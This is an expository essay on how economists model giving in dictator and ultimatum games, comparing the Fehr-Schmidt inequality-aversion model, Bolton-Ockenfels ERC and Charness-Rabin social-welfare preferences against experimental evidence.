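# Inequality aversion and social preferences as explanations of giving: the Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models and their limits

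## Giving money to a stranger: the experiments to be explained

In economics, a person has social preferences if she cares about what other people receive as well as what she receives herself. Two formal models of these preferences have shaped most later work. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people are averse to inequality, meaning that they dislike having less than others and, usually more weakly, having more. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argue instead that people want higher payoffs for everyone, above all for whoever has least. Both models are meant to explain simple laboratory experiments in which people gave money away, or destroyed it, with nothing to gain.

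### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives a sum of money, such as $10, and decides how much of it to pass to a second person, the recipient, who has no say. They play once and neither learns who the other is, so the recipient can't reward or punish the dictator. An allocation (x, y) is a pair of payoffs with the chooser's own first, so a dictator who passes $3 of $10 picks (7, 3). Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) point out in *Dictator game giving* that "game" is a misnomer, since only one person decides anything. This makes the experiment useful, because someone who cares only about her own money picks (10, 0), and strategic concerns about the other player can't explain any other choice.

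Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran the first version in 1986. Students could either split $20 evenly or keep $18 and give away $2, and about three quarters chose the even split. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, suspect that the share was so high because the only alternative was so lopsided. The experimenters also paid only about one student in twenty.

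Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, let dictators choose from a much fuller range of divisions and paid them for their choices. Dictators sat in one room and recipients in another, and the written instructions described the money as "provisionally allocated" to each pair. In the $10 version 79% of dictators passed something, 20% passed exactly half, and the most common gift was $3. So about a fifth kept everything, about three fifths gave something short of half, and hardly anyone gave more than half. The distribution did not differ detectably between $5 and $10, nor between sessions in April and in September. It did differ when the experimenters paid nothing. (Engelmann and Strobel put the share who kept everything nearer a third, probably because they count the $5 sessions as well.)

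Later experiments have mostly found the same. Engel's meta-analysis of the published studies, *Dictator games* (2011), found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average transfer was 28.3% of the sum, according to Cochard and Flage's *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2023). List's *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) gives a similar share of givers as the usual result but a lower average, roughly 20%, presumably because Engel included many variants of the design. Zhang and Ortmann re-ran Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust except for its coding of experiments that let the dictator take money as well as give it.

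### The ultimatum game

Researchers first used the dictator game as a check on an older experiment, the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If she accepts, they divide the sum as proposed, and if she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who also cares only about money and expects this offers the smallest possible positive amount.

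In the ultimatum game studies that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, which have 875 observations in total, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum and fewer than 4% were below 20%. *Theories of Fairness and Reciprocity* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2000), a survey of the evidence, puts the probability that a responder rejects an offer below 20% at between 0.4 and 0.6, and this probability falls as the offer rises. The overall rejection rate is much lower, at 16% of positive offers in a 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues, because proposers make so few low offers.

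Small stakes do not seem to be the reason. Lisa Cameron ran the game in Indonesia for sums worth up to three months of the participants' income. Proposers offered much the same shares as they did with smaller sums, and responders rejected slightly less often. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) cite this and similar experiments, with stakes of up to $10,000, in which many participants still departed from self-interest.

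High offers in the ultimatum game are poor evidence of generosity, though, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will make them too. Forsythe and colleagues ran the ultimatum and dictator games side by side to separate the motives. Proposers offered substantially more than dictators gave, so fairness alone cannot explain the offers. Other experimenters found that the most common ultimatum offer tends to be close to the one that maximises the proposer's expected income. The dictator's gift and the responder's refusal are cleaner evidence against pure selfishness, because in each case the player gives up money for certain and nobody moves afterwards.

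Some economists have read even these choices as mistakes. Some argue that participants learn slowly, because a responder loses little money by refusing a low offer and so has little reason to stop. Others, including Ken Binmore, argue that people bring habits from daily life into the laboratory. In daily life they meet the same partners again, so a reputation for refusing bad deals is useful, but in the laboratory they will not meet them again. Fehr and Schmidt reply in their survey that the responder's decision is too simple for systematic error, and that people do adjust. They put in more effort for a partner they will meet again, and they give less as dictators than they offer as proposers. A theory of social norms could explain this only by assuming that different norms govern different situations. That assumption looked strained in 2000, but it looks less so after two more decades of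 experiments on context.

### What it means for a formula to explain giving

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for the options a person likes better. The predicted choice is the available option with the highest number. Under mild conditions, such a function exists for anyone whose preferences are complete (she can compare any two options) and transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C).

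List notes that the standard axioms leave open whether people care about the income of others. Economists added self-interest as a further assumption, and dictators' gifts contradict only that assumption. Giving can also be consistent behaviour. Engelmann and Strobel report that when James Andreoni and John Miller had people make choices in eight to eleven dictator games, with the cost of giving varying between games, the choices of about 98% of them fitted some well-behaved utility function.

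That figure also shows how easy it is to fit a function to people's choices. If the function may take any shape, some shape will match almost any orderly behaviour. A formula starts to explain behaviour when it has few adjustable numbers, and when researchers can estimate those numbers from one set of choices and use them to predict another. The Fehr-Schmidt and Charness-Rabin models are attempts at such a formula.

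A formula can fit a person's choices without showing why she made them. A dictator who picks (5, 5) may think an even split is fair, feel sorry for the recipient, or worry about what the experimenter will think of her, and the same function can describe all three cases. Fehr and Schmidt accept that their own model's weights can be read in two ways, as a direct concern for equality or as shorthand for how people respond to the intentions they see behind an unequal division. If the dictator gave because she worried about the experimenter, weights estimated from her gifts will be a poor guide to what she does when nobody can see her.

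### Altruism and warm glow

The oldest explanation of giving is altruism, meaning that a person's utility rises with other people's payoffs as well as her own. Economists have used it to explain charitable donations, as Gary Becker did in 1974. In its simplest form, utility is x + wy, where x is her own payoff, y is the other person's, and w is a fixed positive weight. A dictator with $10 who gives g dollars then has utility 10 − (1 − w)g, so she gives nothing if w is below 1 and everything if w is above 1.

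Altruism can explain gifts in between only if each further dollar matters less to whoever receives it. If utility is √x + w√y, for instance, the best gift out of $10 is 10w²/(1 + w²). A person with w = 0 gives nothing, one with w of about 0.65 gives $3, and one with w = 1 gives half. Differences in people's weights can therefore produce gifts of any size. The spike at exactly half is a little hard to explain this way, since a fifth of dictators would need a weight of precisely 1 and almost nobody a larger one.

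Rejected offers are a much bigger problem. A responder offered $2 out of $10 chooses between (2, 8) and (0, 0). Accepting makes both people richer, so a responder who puts any positive weight on the proposer's payoff accepts, whatever the curvature of her utility function. In the simple linear version, she rejects only if 2 + 8w < 0, or w < −1/4, which means that each dollar the proposer gets bothers her more than losing 25 cents herself.

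Letting the weight differ between people in sign as well as size can explain the two games taken separately. A responder with w = −0.3 would reject (2, 8) and accept (5, 5), as many responders do, while kinder people would make the gifts in the dictator game. But this doesn't explain why the same people both give and punish. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter, members of small groups could pay into a common pot that benefited everyone, and could then spend money to cut other members' earnings. Many of those who had paid in also paid to punish those who had not. Fehr and Charness conclude more generally that neither simple altruism nor simple spite is an adequate explanation, because a person who raises another's payoff at her own expense in one situation will lower it at her own expense in another.

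So the weight on the other person's payoff has to change with the situation, and the two models differ over what changes it. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, it depends on who is ahead, so an inequality-averse responder may prefer (0, 0) to (2, 8) because neither person is ahead at (0, 0). Charness and Rabin acknowledge that their social-welfare preferences, which always favour making both people richer, cannot produce a rejection. They attribute rejections to reciprocity, the tendency to treat others better or worse depending on how they have behaved.

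A second older explanation concerns the act of giving. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, Andreoni (1990) proposed that donors may act from social pressure, guilt, sympathy or the wish for a "warm glow", and worked out what follows if people enjoy giving and also care about its results. His evidence came from charity. If a donor cared only about how much a cause received, she would give a dollar less for every dollar the government took from her in tax and passed to the cause. In practice, private giving falls by much less.

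In the dictator game, a dictator who has $10 and wants both players to end with $5 passes $5. If the experimenter first transfers $1 from her to the recipient, she can reach the same result by passing $4. An altruist passes $4. A person motivated by warm glow feels that her own gift has shrunk and tends to pass somewhat more.

Warm glow therefore depends on what the giver could have kept, which the final payoffs don't show. A giver who chooses (5, 5) when she could have had (10, 0) has given something up and can feel good about it, but she has nothing to feel good about if (5, 5) was the only option. Evren and Minardi (2011) build their theory of warm glow on this point, arguing that a person who feels it values having selfish options even when she means to act unselfishly. Warm glow doesn't explain why people refuse low offers, however, because a responder who turns down $2 gives nobody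 anything.

### Only the final payoffs count

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function depends only on the payoffs of the people involved, and so does Charness and Rabin's, apart from a separate part that deals with reciprocity. Models that depend only on payoffs are called distributional models. They leave out the menu (the set of options open to the chooser), where the money came from, and who will learn of the choice.

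If each allocation has a fixed utility, a dictator who prefers (8, 2) to (10, 0) must still prefer (8, 2) when a third option is added to the menu. She may choose the new option if she likes it better still, but she cannot switch from (8, 2) to (10, 0). List's claim that merely changing the choice set "should have no influence on outcomes" goes a bit too far, since she may like a new option best.

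The same reasoning applies to where the money came from. A dictator who starts with $10 and passes $2 ends at (8, 2), and so does one who starts with nothing and takes $8 of the other person's $10. A distributional model treats the two results as identical. It also ignores whether one of the two people earned the $10 or the experimenter handed it out, and whether the recipient will ever know that anybody had a choice.

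Fehr and Schmidt expect a person's aversion to inequality to differ between dealing with a friend and doing business with a stranger, and they note that all the experiments they analyse involve anonymous strangers and neutral wording. That is a reasonable limit on their claim. But an experimenter can change the available options, the source of the money or the audience while keeping the strangers anonymous and the wording neutral. If the models' weights have to be estimated again after each such change, estimates from one experiment no longer predict choices in the next.

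## Fehr and Schmidt: dislike of unequal payoffs

Fehr and Schmidt model the dislike of unequal payoffs with a single formula that explains both why dictators give and why responders refuse low offers.

### The utility function

For two people, someone who receives x while the other person receives y has utility

U(x, y) = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The expression max(y − x, 0) equals the gap between their payoffs if she is behind and zero otherwise. So α is how much her utility falls for each dollar she is behind, and β is how much it falls for each dollar she is ahead. Someone with α = 1 and β = 0.25 values (5, 5) at 5 and (8, 2) at 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. She values (2, 8) at 2 − 6 = −4, which is worse than her value of 0 for (0, 0), so as a responder she would refuse it.

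Collecting terms gives (1 − β)x + βy when she is ahead and (1 + α)x − αy when she is behind, so she is altruistic towards anyone poorer than herself and spiteful towards anyone richer. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a modelling paper on how people read each other's motives, suggests that the dislike of being ahead, often called guilt, may be better understood as conditional altruism, which has the same algebra. A conditional altruist is willing to raise others to her own level but no further.

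For n people, person i compares herself with each of the others in turn:

Uᵢ = xᵢ − (αᵢ/(n − 1)) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − (βᵢ/(n − 1)) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over everyone else in the group. Dividing by n − 1 stops inequality from mattering more, relative to her own money, just because the group is larger. Gaps between other people do not enter. If she has $5 and the other two have $9 and $1, she loses 2α + 2β, and the $8 between those two is no concern of hers.

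Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. They base the claim that being behind hurts more than being ahead on a 1989 study by George Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Max Bazerman, who asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and a comparison person. People ranked outcomes that left them behind well below equal ones. Many also disliked being ahead, but less strongly. Later estimates don't always put α above β. Fehr and Charness cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi, covering 41 articles, in which the averages are 0.43 for α and 0.34 for β. In the dictator experiments alone, the averages are 0.27 for α and 0.39 for β.

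Setting β at 0 or above excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the outcomes of the games in the paper. For example, a dictator who enjoys being ahead keeps everything, just as a selfish dictator would.

Fehr and Schmidt keep β below 1 because a person with β = 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to shrink her lead by a dollar, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. When someone who is behind gives up a dollar, she loses the dollar and also falls a dollar further behind, which costs her 1 + α. Each dollar the other person loses is worth α to her. She will pay a dollar to destroy (1 + α)/α of the other person's dollars, which is $3 if α = 0.5, $2 if α = 1 and $1.25 if α = 4.

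### Dictators and responders

Let the sum in a dictator game be 1 and the gift s. As long as the dictator gives no more than half, she is ahead by (1 − s) − s = 1 − 2s, so her utility is

(1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)s

Her utility rises with s if β is above 0.5 and falls if β is below 0.5. Each dollar she gives costs her a dollar and narrows the gap by two dollars, which is worth 2β to her. If the first dollar is worth giving, so is every further dollar until their payoffs are equal. Giving more would then reduce her own payoff and put her behind, so she stops. The model therefore predicts that a dictator gives exactly half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below 0.5. If β is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between all gifts from nothing to half.

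A responder in the ultimatum game who accepts a share s below one half gets s and trails the proposer by 1 − 2s. Rejecting gives her 0. She accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, that is, if s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

A responder with α = 1/3 rejects offers below 0.2 of the sum. The threshold rises to 0.3 at α = 0.75 and to 1/3 at α = 1. It approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, so nobody refuses an even split. Offers above half are also accepted, because with β below 1 the money outweighs the discomfort of being ahead.

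The threshold is a share, so it doesn't depend on the size of the sum. A responder who refuses 15% of $10 should also refuse 15% of $10,000. Cooper and Kagel (2013) report evidence against this in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, a survey of the experiments. When Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth raised the stakes in Slovakia, the rejection rate for offers below half fell from 26% to 14%. In a later experiment, the highest stakes were a thousand times the lowest. Responders at the highest stakes rejected only 1 offer in 24, though more than three quarters of proposers offered less than 20%. The linear formula is a reasonable approximation for modest sums but a poor one for very large sums.

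A proposer with β above 0.5 offers half, whatever she expects the responder to do. Any other proposer offers the least she thinks the responder will accept, which is quite a lot if enough responders have a high α.

### Competition among proposers

The model became known for its account of markets. In an experiment published in 1991, Alvin Roth and three colleagues had nine proposers offer shares of a sum to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest offer. The losing proposers got nothing. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything in all four countries where they ran the game. In the ultimatum game, proposers in the same countries made the usual high offers and responders refused low ones.

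The model produces this result with everyone's weights unchanged, even though the concern for fairness seems to have vanished. Suppose the sum is $10 and a rival has offered $8. A proposer who lets that offer win gets nothing, while the responder gets $8 and the rival $2. With nine other people to compare herself with, her utility is −10α/9, or about −1.11α. If she offers $8.10 and wins, she has $1.90, the responder is $6.20 ahead of her, and eight losing proposers are $1.90 behind her. Her utility is then about 1.90 − 0.69α − 1.69β. Since β is below 1, she prefers winning whatever her exact weights. The same reasoning applies to any offer short of the whole sum, so the bidding stops only when at least two proposers offer everything. A competing proposer can't make the payoffs equal, as a responder in the ultimatum game can by rejecting, because a rival will make the unequal deal if she doesn't,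 so she has no reason to give up the money.

Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only when none of the competitors can destroy the gains and so force a more equal result. They therefore expect fairness to matter more in labour markets, where an underpaid worker can put in less effort, than in most markets for goods.

Cooper and Kagel doubt this explanation because it assumes that people compare themselves with everyone in the market. They point to an experiment by Kagel and Katherine Wolfe in which a proposer divided $15 among herself and two others, and a random draw then decided which of the two would respond. If the responder rejected, she and the proposer got nothing, but the third person received a consolation prize of up to $12. If the proposer keeps $12 and offers the responder $2 and the third person $1, accepting gives the responder 2 − 5α − 0.5β.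 Rejecting gives her −6α when the prize is $12, so she should accept for any values of her weights. Yet responders rejected 20% of offers when the prize was $12 and 21% when there was no prize. They seem to have ignored the third person.

This counts against the n-person formula, but not against the explanation of competition among proposers. If the proposer above compares herself only with the responder, she gets −8α from losing and 1.90 − 6.20α from winning, so she still bids.

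### The assumed population

To make numerical predictions, Fehr and Schmidt had to specify how common each value of α and β is. They inferred α from the lowest offers that responders accept in the ultimatum game, and similarly inferred β from the proposers' offers. Some responders, for example, reject offers close to an even split, while a larger group rejects anything below about a third, and each of these thresholds corresponds to a value of α.

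| Weight | Share of people | Behaviour in the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 30% | accepts any positive offer |
| α = 0.5 | 30% | accepts 1/4 or more |
| α = 1 | 30% | accepts 1/3 or more |
| α = 4 | 10% | accepts 4/9 or more |
| β = 0 | 30% | offers 1/3 |
| β = 0.25 | 30% | offers 4/9 |
| β = 0.6 | 40% | offers 1/2 |

Even a completely selfish proposer offers a third here. If she offers a quarter, 60% of responders accept and she expects 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45 of the sum. If she offers a third, 90% accept and she expects 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If she offers 4/9, everyone accepts, but she keeps only 0.56.

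The offers narrow each β only to a range. Anyone with a β between 0.5 and 1 offers half, so 0.6 is one of many possible values, and critics have disputed how Fehr and Schmidt chose it. The exact value doesn't matter in the dictator game, where the prediction depends only on whether β is above or below 0.5, but it does matter in some of the other games to which they apply the same population.

In one of these games, members of a group of four can pay into a common pot. Without punishment, and with a typical return from the pot, cooperation can last only if all four members have β above 0.5, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. In the experiments, 73% of people paid in nothing in the final round. When members can pay to punish each other, cooperation can last if one or two of them mind being behind strongly enough to punish those who hold back. In the assumed population, the chance of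 such a group is 61%, and in the experiment roughly 80% of people contributed everything. For this calculation, Fehr and Schmidt also had to assume that the people with the highest α have the highest β, which they call "clearly not fully realistic".

On that assumption, 70% of people are averse to inequality in both directions. Fehr and Charness collect studies that sort people into types using long lists of choices between an equal and an unequal allocation. These studies classified 7% to 12% of people as inequality-averse in five student samples, and 23% to 68% in samples of the general population from Denmark, Germany and the United States. So 70% is roughly right for the general German population, which is at the top of that range, but far too high for students, who were the usual participants in the early experiments.

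### Gifts between nothing and half

In the dictator game, the model predicts that the 40% of people assumed to have β = 0.6 will give half and the other 60% will give nothing. In the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60% of dictators gave something in between, so the model can account for at most the other 40%. It does better with an experiment by Andreoni and Miller, in which about 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave something in between.

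Fehr and Schmidt accept that the data refute this prediction, and they put the failure down to the straight lines in their formula, which they had chosen for simplicity. Their repair is to let the loss from being ahead rise faster than the gap itself. They don't commit themselves to a particular function, but a simple one shows how it works. Let the dictator's utility be

(1 − s) − b(1 − 2s)²

where b is the strength of her dislike of being ahead. Passing a little more costs her the same at every point, while the relief it brings shrinks as the gap closes. The slope of this function is −1 + 4b(1 − 2s), and setting it to zero gives the best gift:

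s = 1/2 − 1/(8b)

If b is 0.25 or less, she gives nothing. With b = 0.5 she gives a quarter, with b = 0.625 she gives 3/10, which is the most common gift in the $10 game, and with b = 1 she gives 3/8. Differences in b between people can therefore produce the whole spread of gifts below half.

But no value of b produces a gift of exactly half. When the two payoffs are almost equal, the squared gap is so small that closing it isn't worth the money, so the repaired function can't account for the fifth of dictators who split the sum evenly. Keeping the straight-line loss alongside the squared one solves this. With utility (1 − s) − β(1 − 2s) − b(1 − 2s)², a dictator gives half if β is above 0.5, and otherwise gives 1/2 − (1 − 2β)/(8b), or nothing if that is negative. However, each person now needs two parameters, β and b, which together can fit any gift up to half, and we can't infer both from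 a single gift.

The squared loss also makes the share given depend on the size of the sum. If the loss depends on the square of the gap in dollars, a dictator who gives a quarter of $5 will give 3/8 of $10. Forsythe and colleagues detected no difference in the share given between the two sums. Measuring the gap as a share of the total, as the formula above does, avoids the problem.

Cooper and Kagel report a more basic objection from Julio Rotemberg. Splitting evenly requires a β above one half, meaning that a person would rather give a dollar to somebody poorer than keep it. He finds that much altruism implausible, and making utility nonlinear does not help, since the last dollar before an even split still has to be worth giving. Cooper and Kagel think that people who give half are probably following a social norm in order to look fair, and that no function of payoffs describes them well.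 *Inferring Hidden Motives* makes a related point about gifts between nothing and half. Models predict these gifts only if the modeller adds something, such as a comparison term or nonlinear utility, together with a rule that lets chance affect the choice. What we can infer about altruism from a gift therefore depends on what the modeller added.

### Caring about one's share of the total

Bolton and Ockenfels (2000) independently developed a similar model called ERC, short for equity, reciprocity and competition. In their model a person cares about her own payoff and her share of the total payoff. For a given payoff of her own, she is happiest with an equal share, 1/n. The squared loss above fits this description for two people, since 1 − 2s depends only on how far the dictator's share is from one half.

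The Fehr-Schmidt and Bolton-Ockenfels models mostly agree when there are two people, but they fail in opposite ways in the dictator game. Fehr and Schmidt's utility function is linear, so it predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, and it can't explain gifts in between. In Bolton and Ockenfels's model, a tiny departure from equality reduces utility by almost nothing, so dictators may give various amounts but always keep more than half. That model can't explain even splits.

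Colin Camerer described a game that separates the two models. Suppose rejecting an offer cuts both payoffs to a tenth instead of to zero, so a responder who refuses (2, 8) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Her share is a fifth either way, so a person who cares only about her payoff and her share accepts the $2. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, rejection reduces the gap from $6 to $0.60, and she rejects if α is above 1/3, just as in the ordinary game. Suleiman had run games of this kind in 1996, varying how much of the money a rejection destroyed. Fehr and Schmidt report in their survey that proposers offered much more when rejection destroyed more. Their model is consistent with this, because a proposer who fears rejection then has more to lose. If responders cared only about payoffs and shares, they would accept every positive offer unless rejection destroyed everything, and proposers would have no reason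 to raise their offers gradually as rejection destroyed more.

The models also differ when there are three people. In the earlier example, one person has $5 while the others have $9 and $1. She has exactly a third of the total, so in Ockenfels and Bolton's model she is as content as if all three had $5. In Fehr and Schmidt's model she loses 2α + 2β. Some evidence favours Ockenfels and Bolton's simpler model. In a three-person ultimatum game that Werner Güth and Eric van Damme ran in the 1990s, proposers left very little for a third person who had no say, and responders did not refuse on that person's behalf. According to Cooper and Kagel, responders who knew the whole division never refused offers of around 40%, whereas people refuse about 20% of such offers in the two-person game. That makes sense if an equal share is now a third. But Ockenfels and Bolton's model also implies that Kagel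 and Wolfe's responders would accept any positive offer when the third person stood to receive a prize, and they refused some.

Fehr and Schmidt's main objection concerns punishment. If three members of a group pay into the common pot and one does not, each of the three earns less than the group average. A contributor can raise her share by cutting anyone's earnings, and it makes no difference to her whether she cuts the free rider's or a fellow contributor's. So a concern for one's share alone does not explain why contributors punish the free rider.

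### What the authors concede

Fehr and Schmidt called the motive in their model inequity aversion, a dislike of unfair outcomes, and treated equality as a stand-in for fairness only under the conditions of their experiments. Participants arrive as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles by chance, so an even split is the natural reference point. Under other conditions, such as when one person has earned the money, the fair division may well be unequal, and the model doesn't specify what it is.

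Fehr and Schmidt also make an assumption about whom people compare themselves with. In the laboratory, they assume that each player compares herself with everyone else in the game. Outside it, the comparison group depends on the setting, and they cite Truman Bewley's finding that workers in non-union firms compare themselves only with their own firm and the people in it. Cooper and Kagel add that the model ignores what people own outside the laboratory, which amounts to assuming that it is the same for everyone or doesn't affect their choices. A dictator, for example, doesn't know whether the stranger who receives her $3 is richer than she is.

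The model describes the stable behaviour that people reach after several rounds, but does not explain how they get there. It also leaves out intentions, because the theory available for modelling them was hard to apply to games with more than two people, though Fehr and Schmidt accept that α may be higher when somebody makes an unequal offer on purpose. As long as offers are deliberate, they expect a person's weights to stay the same from one game to the next. Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis provides evidence against this. In games where players respond to one another, α averages 0.73 and β averages 0.21, compared with 0.27 and 0.39 in dictator experiments.

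## Charness and Rabin: helping the worst-off and raising the total

Charness and Rabin object that the games behind Fehr and Schmidt's model could hardly have produced evidence against it. A responder who rejects (2, 8) closes a gap of $6, but she also punishes the proposer for a mean offer. In these games, people could destroy money only when they had a reason to retaliate, and only in ways that reduced inequality. When a dictator gives away money from (10, 0), the gap narrows until the payoffs are equal, so helping the poorer person also reduces inequality. Inequality aversion may fit the results so well because the games left people almost no other way to depart from self-interest.

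The ordinary dictator game also keeps the total fixed, so someone who would give up $1 to bring a stranger $14 has no way to show it. Charness and Rabin therefore gave people simple choices that could raise or lower the total and make payoffs more or less equal, at varying cost to the person choosing.

### Two weights

In their two-person model, utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, and the weight on the other person's payoff depends on who is ahead:

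U(x, y) = (1 − ρ)x + ρy when she is ahead

U(x, y) = (1 − σ)x + σy when she is behind

A third parameter lowers both weights when the other person has behaved badly. Without it, the model is purely distributional.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula for two people is the same function, with ρ = β and σ = −α. Different ranges of ρ and σ correspond to different kinds of preferences.

| Preferences | Weights | Attitude to the other person's payoff |
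|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | ρ = σ = 0 | doesn't care about it |
| Competitive | σ ≤ ρ < 0 | always wants it lower |
| Inequality aversion | σ < 0 < ρ < 1 | wants it higher when ahead and lower when behind |
| Social welfare | 0 < σ ≤ ρ ≤ 1 | always wants it higher, and usually more so when ahead |

So for two people the models treat ρ the same way but give σ opposite signs. Someone with σ = 0.2 would pay up to 25 cents to give a richer person another dollar. Someone with σ = −0.2, which means α = 0.2, would pay up to 17 cents to take a dollar away from a richer person. Fehr and Schmidt also require α to be at least as large as β. Charness and Rabin drop that requirement when they test inequality aversion, which makes it easier for it to fit the data.

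In the ordinary dictator game, both models predict that a dictator gives half if ρ is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. She gives more than half only if σ is above 0.5, which would mean caring more about a richer person's money than about her own. Like Fehr and Schmidt's original formula, social-welfare preferences in this form therefore don't explain a gift of $3 out of $10.

### The worst-off and the total

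For larger groups, Charness and Rabin start from a measure of how good an allocation is for everyone:

W = δ · min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ) · (x₁ + … + xₙ)

The weight δ lies between 0 and 1. If δ = 1, only the lowest payoff matters, a standard that economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. If δ = 0, only the total matters. Person i then weighs this measure against her own payoff:

Vᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λW

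Someone with λ = 0 is selfish, and someone with λ = 1 gives her own payoff no special importance.

The two-person weights follow from this formula. If there are two people and the chooser is ahead, the lowest payoff is y, and her utility is

(1 − λ)x + λδy + λ(1 − δ)(x + y) = (1 − λδ)x + λy

If she is behind, the lowest payoff is her own, and her utility is

(1 − λ)x + λδx + λ(1 − δ)(x + y) = x + λ(1 − δ)y

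In both cases the weights on x and y add up to 1 + λ(1 − δ). Dividing by that sum doesn't change which option she prefers, and it gives

ρ = λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) and σ = λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ))

With λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, ρ is 0.4 and σ is 0.2. If λ stays at 0.5 but her only social concern is the total (δ = 0), both weights are 1/3 and she is a simple altruist. If her only social concern is the lowest payoff (δ = 1), ρ is 0.5 and σ is 0. In general σ/ρ = 1 − δ, so she cares about a richer person's payoff only to the extent that she cares about the total, and σ can be zero but never negative.

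### What people chose

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games in Barcelona and Berkeley in 1998 and 1999, in which 467 participants made 1,697 decisions. The 319 participants in Barcelona were mostly economics and business undergraduates, while the 148 in Berkeley came from a wider range of subjects. A hundred units of laboratory money were worth about 70 cents in Barcelona and $1 in Berkeley. Each participant made two to eight choices, with anonymous partners, and the experimenters paid them for one or two outcomes picked at random.

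The two-person dictator games are the cleanest evidence on distributional preferences because, unlike in many of the other games, the other person did not move first. Each offered two options. The table gives the condition for preferring option B, the share who would pick B if α and β were distributed as Fehr and Schmidt assume, and the share who picked it.

| Option A | Option B | Prefers B if | Fehr-Schmidt population | Actual choices of B |
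|---|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) | (400, 750) | σ > 0 | 30% at most | 69% of 26 people |
| (400, 400) | (375, 750) | σ > 0.067 | 0% | 48% of 48 people in Barcelona, 50% of 32 in Berkeley |
| (200, 800) | (0, 0) | σ < −1/3 | 70% | 0% of 36 people |
| (600, 300) | (500, 700) | 3ρ + 2σ > 1 | 0% | 33% of 36 people |
| (700, 200) | (600, 600) | ρ > 0.2 | 70% | 73% of 22 people |
| (800, 0) | (400, 400) | ρ > 0.5 | 40% | 22% of 32 people |

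The chooser receives 400 whether she picks (400, 400) or (400, 750). Her utility from (400, 750) is 400 + 350σ, so she prefers it if σ is positive and rejects it if σ is negative. The 31% who chose (400, 400) reduced the other person's payoff by 350 to avoid being behind. Charness and Rabin found no higher rate of this behaviour in their data, and here it cost the chooser nothing.

In one choice, a person can take (400, 400) or give up 25 units to raise the other person's payoff by 350, which gives (375, 750), with their own payoff listed first. In Charness and Rabin's model, the utility of (375, 750) is 375 + 375σ, which exceeds 400 only if σ is above 25/375, or 0.067. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, it is 375 − 375α, which is below 400 for any α of zero or more. A selfish or competitive person wouldn't choose (375, 750) either. Yet 39 of the 80 people who faced this choice gave up the 25 units,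 even though it left them behind. This is the best evidence in the paper for a positive σ, although the price was low, at $1 for every $14 the other person gained.

Nobody chose (0, 0) over (200, 800), though many responders in the ultimatum game reject this division. Fehr and Schmidt's 70% comes from such responders, who were reacting to a proposer's offer, whereas here nobody had made an offer. The result doesn't prove that rejections are retaliation. Only about a tenth of Charness and Rabin's participants chose (0, 0) when the other player had first turned down an equal split, far fewer than in most ultimatum experiments.

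In two of the games, the chooser could give up 100 to give the other person 400 more. A simple altruist, who puts the same weight on the other person's payoff in every situation, would do this in both games if that weight were above 0.2. But only 33% moved from (600, 300) to (500, 700), while 73% moved from (700, 200) to (600, 600). The samples are small and came from different cities, but the difference is large. It suggests that people are much less willing to help someone if helping puts them behind.

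Both models predict a difference in that direction, but Fehr and Schmidt's makes it too large. An inequality-averse person prefers (500, 700) to (600, 300) only if 500 − 200α > 600 − 300β, which simplifies to 3β > 1 + 2α. If α is at least as large as β, this requires β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. Nobody in their model would choose (500, 700), but a third of people did. Charness and Rabin still counted these choices as consistent with inequality aversion because they had dropped the requirement that α be at least as large as β.

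The choice between (800, 0) and (400, 400) is a dictator game in which the chooser can only keep everything or split evenly. The share who split evenly, 22%, is close to the fifth of dictators who passed half in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues. Overall, the population Fehr and Schmidt assume predicts choices fairly well when the chooser starts ahead and the other option is an equal split, but badly whenever she could end up behind.

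### Dividing money between two others

Charness and Rabin also asked some people to choose between allocations for two other people. They kept the choosers' own payoff fixed and didn't tell them what it was, so that they wouldn't compare themselves with the others. In one game, 54% of 24 people gave the two others 750 and 375 instead of 400 each. In another, only 18% of 22 people gave them 1200 and 0 instead of 400 each.

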